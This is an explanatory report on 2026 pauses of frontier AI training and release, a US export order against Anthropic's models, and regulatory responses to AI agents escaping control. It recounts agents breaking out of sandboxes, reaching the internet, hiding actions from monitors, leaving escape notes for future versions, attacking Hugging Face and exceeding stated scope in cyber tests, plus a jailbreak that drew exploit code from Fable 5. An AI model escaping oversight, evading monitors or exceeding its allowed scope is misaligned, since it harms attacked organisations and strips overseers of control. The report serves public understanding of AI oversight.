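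OpenAI also introduced a rule for much shorter stops. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff from three teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The default in unclear cases is now to stop, which reverses the assumption behind the June decision to let an ExploitGym run continue after an alert.

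Anthropic cut back some of its work that summer after finding that Claude models had broken into real organisations. According to its August post on alignment and security, it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk RL environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Halting the evaluations removed an immediate danger, but also a source of evidence about what the models could do.

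#### OpenAI's September pause

Despite the August repairs, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access and query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other tool-using training, testing and running of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI had earlier given the date as 20 September, which fits its later statement that the pause lasted 11 days.

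OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. Before resuming training, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents got out of sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and barred internet access during frontier training.

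This was a much better use of a pause than waiting, because the testers found weaknesses. OpenAI said they found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. But that doesn't rule out routes that are hard to use, or easy ones where a monitor would catch the agent only after it was out.

OpenAI may also have met only part of its condition for restarting. In September it said it would wait until it was confident in both additional safeguards and better alignment, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Press accounts of the restart describe stronger security, monitoring and shutdown systems, but no evidence that the models had become less inclined to escape.

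### Anthropic's postponed model and the 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident led to the decision. Anthropic wanted to better protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

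Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the pretraining delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

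Anthropic's six-week delay applied to a model that it had not yet started to pretrain. Some coverage confused this delay with two other measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and had limited its own use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both measures but treats the six weeks as a delay to a release.

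Anthropic also began experimenting with a 14-day waiting period. For that long after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Staff can use the model for safety and security research during the wait, once Anthropic has found it safe for internal use. The company aims to give researchers time to study each new model and to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei favours a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

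The concern has some basis in Anthropic's own work. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, and estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the increase.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial concession, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. Both claims can be true, because a company can lose weeks to its rivals while the field as a whole barely slows down,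 particularly if the company's other research continues. Lifland's estimate also leaves out the value of better security, another benefit of a pause.

He expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. He estimated that if Anthropic applied it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. These figures come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a short wait repeated for every new AI model could matter more than one longer delay.

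| Company and date | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Exit condition | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Release of the full GPT-2 | Fear of misuse | About nine months | No fixed test; OpenAI watched for misuse of smaller versions | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Staff warning about biological weapons | Almost a week | Tests showing the model was below a set danger level | Nobody at the time; Bloomberg reported it later |
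| OpenAI, July 2025 | Release of an open-weight model | Need for more safety tests | Under four weeks | None stated | Altman |
| Anthropic, 2026 | General release of Mythos | Skill at exploiting software flaws | February to June, by Amodei's account | Unclear | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | RL training of models meant for release | Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
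| OpenAI, August 2026 | Its largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August | Evidence of alignment from smaller runs | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | External cyber evaluations and some RL environments | Break-ins by Claude models | Several weeks for the environments | Unclear | Anthropic |
| Meta, 2026 | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear | Zuckerberg |
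| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and running of top models with tools | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Confidence in safeguards and alignment | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on honesty and scope | Permanent for this version | None | The Wall Street Journal, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Weak misuse classifiers | Open-ended | Better classifiers | Amodei |
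| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Full internal use of a frontier model | Need for more testing and stronger controls | Unclear | Unclear | Amodei |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of the next model | No incident; a wish for higher standards | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Anthropic's prospectus, then Amodei |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors | Fear of runaway self-improvement | 14 days per model | The end of the period | Amodei |

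### Why companies held back

Every company here gave safety as a reason, and in several cases clear evidence supported it. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company before the August pause, and one had reached the internet before the September pause. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the evidence came from internal tests. Anthropic based its postponement more on a forecast. Amodei (2026) had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up with the models' abilities.

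Legal risk may have added to the pressure on OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, whose lawsuit against the company began in June, asked a state court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI shelved the model in the same week as a Senate hearing on rogue agents. The timing is weak evidence of legal pressure, because a safety team and a legal team would probably give the same advice about a model that exceeds its instructions. If customers had used Astra, anyone it harmed might have sued.

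Anthropic's decision is harder to separate from its stock market listing on 19 November. Amodei published his essay 11 days later, when investors and journalists were paying close attention. According to Tech Trenches, however, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where it also listed safety measures among the risks to its revenue and competitive position. This is evidence that Anthropic did not invent the delay after the listing, but it does not explain why Amodei waited until after the listing to make the delay a public example.

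Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but that rise does not show what investors thought of the delay. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

Good publicity is part of Anthropic's stated strategy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the company tries to start a "Race to the Top", in which its safety practices attract recruits and rivals then copy those practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. On this view, a pause achieves more if people hear about it. Critics reply that calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. The same announcement can promote a safety practice and advertise a product, so wanting publicity is weak evidence that the danger is invented. Publicity is an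 unlikely motive for the delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Anthropic held the model back months before the public heard about it.

Competition generally discourages restraint. Amodei called the decision to delay Claude 3.7 Sonnet "painful" because of market pressure, and most later pauses were also short. Companies also chose what to stop so as to limit their losses. Anthropic postponed a future model but released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI gave up one version of Astra but kept selling its predecessor. Amodei still thinks a full stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. But rivals can make restraint easier if they have had similar incidents. By late September 2026, Altman and Amodei were both calling for the industry to slow down, so each had less reason to fear that the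 other would exploit a short pause.

### What outsiders could check

Anyone can confirm that a company has not released a model, but the reason is harder to check. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public evidence comes mainly from Jain's statements and press reports, which give no test scores. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the model fell below OpenAI's standard, or whether OpenAI would have released it with slightly better results.

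The best independent evidence concerns GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it continued after the testers had told it that anything not listed was off limits. These results make Jain's concern about scope more believable, but they also make it less clear why OpenAI released Astra and not GPT-6.1. Astra's production safeguards may partly explain the decision.

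Outsiders know far less about pauses in training. OpenAI announced its August pause after it had already begun, and the public learned of the October restart three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

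Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day the postponed pretraining begins. The prospectus is stronger evidence than a blog post, because a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors. But investors cannot use it to check whether Anthropic's security and alignment have improved enough to justify starting in January.

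Anthropic has let outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside the company with what it calls "employee-like access". These evaluators might be able to use computing records to confirm that a large training run has not started. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept its promise of such access, partly because each wants to protect its intellectual property. Even with full access, the 14-day wait would be harder to check, because an evaluator would have to judge the purpose of each use of a new model, and research that makes a model safer can also make its successor more capable.

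## What happened when a government ordered an AI model withdrawn?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. This was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Officials feared misuse by hackers and foreign spies, and nobody claimed that the Claude models had done anything unprompted. The order came a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

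### Before the order

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, the White House had issued an executive order on testing frontier models before release. President Trump had put off an earlier version because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, and the slimmer text he eventually issued explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Under the order, developers could voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access (S&P Global, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that officials told Anthropic its June release would be the first test of this arrangement.

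Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos models, largely because attackers could use them to threaten the global financial system. The first 12 companies to receive Mythos Preview in April were US technology and financial firms, which were given it to repair their own software. People responsible for the safety of banks therefore had reason to want banks to have the model but to keep it from almost everyone else. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning" and sided with the administration, as the law firm Steptoe noted.

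Anthropic and the administration also had reasons to distrust each other. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which it had never done to a US business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

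Officials and Anthropic also disagreed over who had access to Mythos. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said one foreign recipient had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and it threatened export controls. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut that recipient off without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

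### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive use.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the government. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he raised the matter during a call about something else and that officials encouraged him to contact Bessent, which he did the same day. Cai and Haslett's Politico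 article *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026) cites a person who said Amazon was answering an official request for feedback.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Dario Amodei refused to fix the flaw or take the model down. Anthropic's side says that the government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat, and that the company never refused to fix anything. In both accounts, Amodei argued on calls that a narrow bypass was much less dangerous than officials believed. People who wanted the model offline that evening may have heard this as a refusal.

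The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign customers in New York and Anthropic's foreign employees. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

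A US official told Axios that when Amodei called Lutnick to say the letter effectively meant taking the models down, Lutnick answered that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). On that account, the shutdown for everyone was deliberate rather than a drafting mistake, and the rule about nationality was a legal means of achieving it.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

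Anthropic says that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of attack code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which defenders do every day.

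Officials gave Fox Business a far more alarming account. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. If this is true, anyone with a Fable subscription could have had a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. The government published no technical evidence with its order, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

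The government did have some evidence of its own. Cai and Haslett report that officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If that evaluation began with Jassy's warning, it took little more than a day, though government testers had already spent time testing Fable's safeguards before the launch.

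Anthropic's account is the better documented of the two, but the company had a lot of money at stake and ran the comparison itself. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, backed Anthropic's position in an open letter two days after the order. Their support makes it more plausible that the reported flaws were ordinary, but they had their own interest in the matter, because the order had taken a useful tool away from people who defend software.

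The comparison with weaker models is good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of the most that someone could have obtained with the same trick. Even a jailbreak that yields little of value shows that the safeguards can be bypassed. Anthropic responded that it had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak got only into that margin. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials seem to have assumed that getting into the margin would also give access to what lay beyond it.

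No agreed scale existed for settling such an argument. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

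As Anthropic describes it, Amazon's method would score low on the first two criteria. It might well score high on the last two, because asking a model to repair code takes little skill. Most of the disagreement in June was about the first two.

This jailbreak was probably minor, judging by the public evidence, although officials could not be sure of that on the Friday evening. A brief halt while testers found out what the method could do would have been defensible even if serious danger was unlikely. But the order was badly designed for that purpose, because it applied "until further notice" and named no test that Anthropic had to pass.

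### The terms of return

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and each implied a different way to end it. If the problem was the jailbreak, as Sacks said, Anthropic could fix it. Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, which a better classifier would only partly reduce. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to suspicions that a China-linked group had already reached Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down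 until the government had strengthened its own systems, a condition Anthropic could do little to meet.

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the restriction and who would decide. In the same letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other models on sale had the same abilities and whether the department had tested them to the same standard.

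Meanwhile Anthropic had sent engineers to Washington. It wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate, a US official told Axios. Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the method in Amazon's report. The company says it succeeds in more than 99% of cases, and that the answers in the rest may lack the detail an attacker would need.

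Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging work more often, but has not said how much more often. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and notifies the user. The user therefore typically gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal. Without a figure for the increase, nobody outside the company can judge whether the improvement justifies the extra false alarms, especially if the blocked method was mostly useful for repairing software.

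On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and included foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Lutnick's letter that day relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of either model. The department kept the right to bring the controls back.

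Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and computing power for government tests. Some of these commitments continued existing work. The government also compromised. According to press accounts from the first week, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which most specialists consider impossible. They eventually accepted a fix for one bypass method and closer cooperation. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide withdrawal.

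The shutdown also harmed people who had no part in the dispute. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that the company said it had instantly lost the tool at the centre of its development work and called the harm "existential". That word seems strong for a tool that had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Still, a business that had started to build on Fable 5 had no warning of the shutdown and no date for the model's return.

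### Does export law fit?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

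The most detailed independent analysis is by a law firm, in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter relied on two provisions. One is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for that second worry, given what Mythos can reportedly do. It also identifies three difficulties:

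- Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code.
- Customers use Fable 5 remotely and never receive a copy. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department's export bureau said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it did not have that power already.
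- The regulation on military intelligence concerns specific countries, but the order applied to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies.

An essay in the Harvard Law Review considers whether the department could have restricted the models' output, since users plainly do receive the answers. But the letter named the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items anyone could make with them. The essay and Mayer Brown both discuss the alternative of adding a category of model to the department's published control list. Every developer would then know which abilities trigger a restriction.

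Other lawyers were divided. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also raise free speech problems, because courts have treated published code as protected speech. A writer in Lawfare thought the order had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework, unlike the one for the supply chain label, but was writing before the department's legal reasoning was public. Legion dropped its case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a note by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. That lawsuit therefore produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

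Export law would have been a poor tool for this problem even if a court had upheld the order. A jailbreak is as dangerous when an American criminal uses it as when a foreign one does, but the order's terms restricted only foreigners. It protected Americans from American hackers only because Anthropic could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones. A company that checked passports could have complied with the order and still left the jailbreak available to over 300 million Americans.

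Export law was attractive because it was fast. Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments help to review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. This is useful in an emergency, but it also means that one department can withdraw a product from the market without publishing its reasons. Anthropic objected mainly to that, although it says it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases.

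### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary system

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The White House had asked for the limit because of the model's advanced abilities. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI called the limit a short-term step toward wider release and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available by the time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

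The request to OpenAI is evidence against the popular theory that the Anthropic order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks and a White House official both denied a connection. If officials had only wanted to punish Anthropic, they would have had no reason to hold back its main rival two weeks later, or to end the punishment so quickly. Still, they threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties but only made a request to OpenAI. Mistrust from the earlier quarrels may well explain part of that difference, since officials complained at length to reporters about Anthropic's attitude.

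The law did not require OpenAI to cooperate, but the company had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight. Kessler made the connection himself in July, when a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they ignored the executive order's process. A developer that expects punishment for declining a voluntary review will treat the review much like a licensing requirement, but without the standards, deadlines and way to appeal that a licensing law would provide.

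The European Commission warned that the export controls should not discriminate. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order undermined the government's own programme for selling American AI abroad. Foreign companies have less reason to build on a model that the US government can withdraw in an evening.

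These measures also did not cover companies' own testing, a gap that became obvious within weeks. The GPT-5.6 arrangement governed which customers could use the model, but the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal tests.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

A government had forced a major AI product offline once before, over data protection rather than hacking skills or control of the system. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no adequate legal basis for training on so much of it, and did not check users' ages. It also noted that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.

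The first order was abrupt, like the American one. But less than two weeks later, the Garante published a list of conditions and a deadline of 30 April. OpenAI had to post a clear privacy notice, state a valid legal basis for its training, let people object to the use of their data and have errors corrected or deleted, and ask users their age. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the block began. It could do so before introducing a fuller age-verification system because that had a later deadline.

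The Garante had an easier job than the Commerce Department. OpenAI could block a country by users' location, while Anthropic had no quick way to identify its users' nationality. Compliance was also easier to check, because anyone can see whether a website has a privacy notice, while resistance to jailbreaks is a matter of degree and testers can always look for another jailbreak. The Italian conditions were weakest on the problem most like jailbreaks, which was false statements about people. OpenAI said it was not yet technically able to correct them, and the Garante accepted an offer to delete the data instead.

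Commerce could still have copied the method. It might have named a set of known jailbreaks, the share that Fable 5 had to block and the agency that would run the test. Anthropic would then have known on the first weekend what it had to achieve, and its customers could have roughly guessed how long they would wait.

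## How have regulators, lawmakers and prosecutors responded to agents that escaped?

By early December 2026, Alabama, California and Delaware had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and California had sued the company. Six technology companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Congress had passed no law on the subject. These responses differ in legal force. A prime minister's appeal binds nobody, a subpoena obliges a company to hand over documents, and a court can order the company to change how it works.

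### Appeals and talks between governments

On 30 November 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on AI. VandeHei and Allen report in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that the pact would rest on the single principle that humans must always control AI. Governments could sign it and still disagree about, for example, whether a person must approve every important action or only be able to switch a system off.

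In September the United States and China agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks. Neither step obliges either country to limit what its companies build. The channel could still be useful, because the victim of an autonomous attack may not know who is behind it. Hugging Face at first did not. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have suspected an American intelligence agency. The United States could calm such a situation by quickly explaining that a company's test had gone wrong, provided the company had noticed the problem by then.

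### The White House Accord

After the attack, the Trump administration at first dealt with the industry in private. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House on 4 August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. The government kept its rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

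On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe four layers of checks that each company promises to set up:

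- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and that keep them from hacking or reaching technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets faults fixed
- an external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and sees that the company acts on them

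The accord is not legally binding and has no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". It does not name a common auditor or a testing method, but the companies promise to meet regularly to work out standards. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* points out that the document leaves room for a later law or regulation to make the measures compulsory.

The accord's best feature is that it covers training as well as products, unlike the June order against Anthropic and the request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6.

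More monitoring alone might not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after an alert in June. An outside auditor who examined how staff handled such alerts might have found this weakness earlier. METR and Redwood Research found serious faults when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, which is some reason to expect outside checks to work. But each company will hire its own auditor, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

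The board committee will probably make the least difference at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg could use his votes to replace directors who displeased him.

The signatories set dates for these promises only on 3 December, nine weeks after they signed. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what they agreed with the administration. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will keep models out of systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Four weeks is very little time to hire an auditor for work that few organisations have done, but the dates are an improvement because outsiders can now see whether a company misses one.

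The accord could also gain some legal force indirectly. US law bars companies from deceiving consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated a broken public promise as a form of deception. A company that advertised its compliance but had never set up the controls might face a case. However, it is harder to prove that a company broke a vague promise, and the accord is only one page long, which leaves little room for detail.

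#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It cannot make binding rules on its own. Its main task is to send the president recommendations within 120 days, by February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" from the president's council of science advisers at its first official meeting, on 15 October. David Sacks, who co-chairs the council, has publicly opposed the rules that Anthropic wants, so people who favour those rules may distrust the report if it finds little need for them.

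Clayton has sounded tougher than the accord. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said a developer cannot escape blame by arguing that its agent acted autonomously. He said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He also said the task force was considering a requirement to report incidents.

A duty to report incidents would help only once a company knew about them. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after it found out, so a legal deadline would hardly have sped up the disclosure. The long delay came earlier, before anyone at the company had noticed. A reporting duty would therefore need to come with a duty to monitor agents, because companies that monitored less would detect and report fewer incidents.

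### Letters and subpoenas

State attorneys general, who are their states' chief legal officers and mostly elected, reacted faster than anyone in Washington. By 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI announced its involvement, 15 of them had written to the company. All were Republicans, from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania.

In the letter, the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the incident, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that such tests were safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The records they wanted included any notes an agent had left for "future versions of itself" on how to escape OpenAI's controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026).

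The demand to stop testing had no legal force because it came in a letter, not a court order. OpenAI stopped and restarted much of its work over the following months, but the company itself set the conditions for restarting. The demand about records was more serious, because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence when it has reason to expect a lawsuit.

OpenAI was running the experimental model in an internal test, although Pennsylvania's announcement says the company "released" it in July. The letter says OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, among others. Consumer protection law is difficult to apply here because it mostly concerns what a company sells and what it tells its customers, and no customer was using this model.

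State attorneys general then served OpenAI with subpoenas, which the company could ask a court to narrow but could not simply ignore. Alabama's attorney general, who had signed the August letter, served one on 24 August, as Gold (2026) reports in *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena on 1 October. Its questions went beyond Hugging Face to other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The department also invited anyone with information to come forward, which gave worried employees another place to take their concerns.

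Delaware acted later but may have more power than most states. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that the state had served an investigative subpoena, a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring. The terms of that approval require directors to ignore profit in decisions about safety. If the documents suggest that directors let commercial pressure decide how the company tested its models, Delaware could argue that OpenAI broke those terms, which Alabama cannot do because it has no such agreement to enforce.

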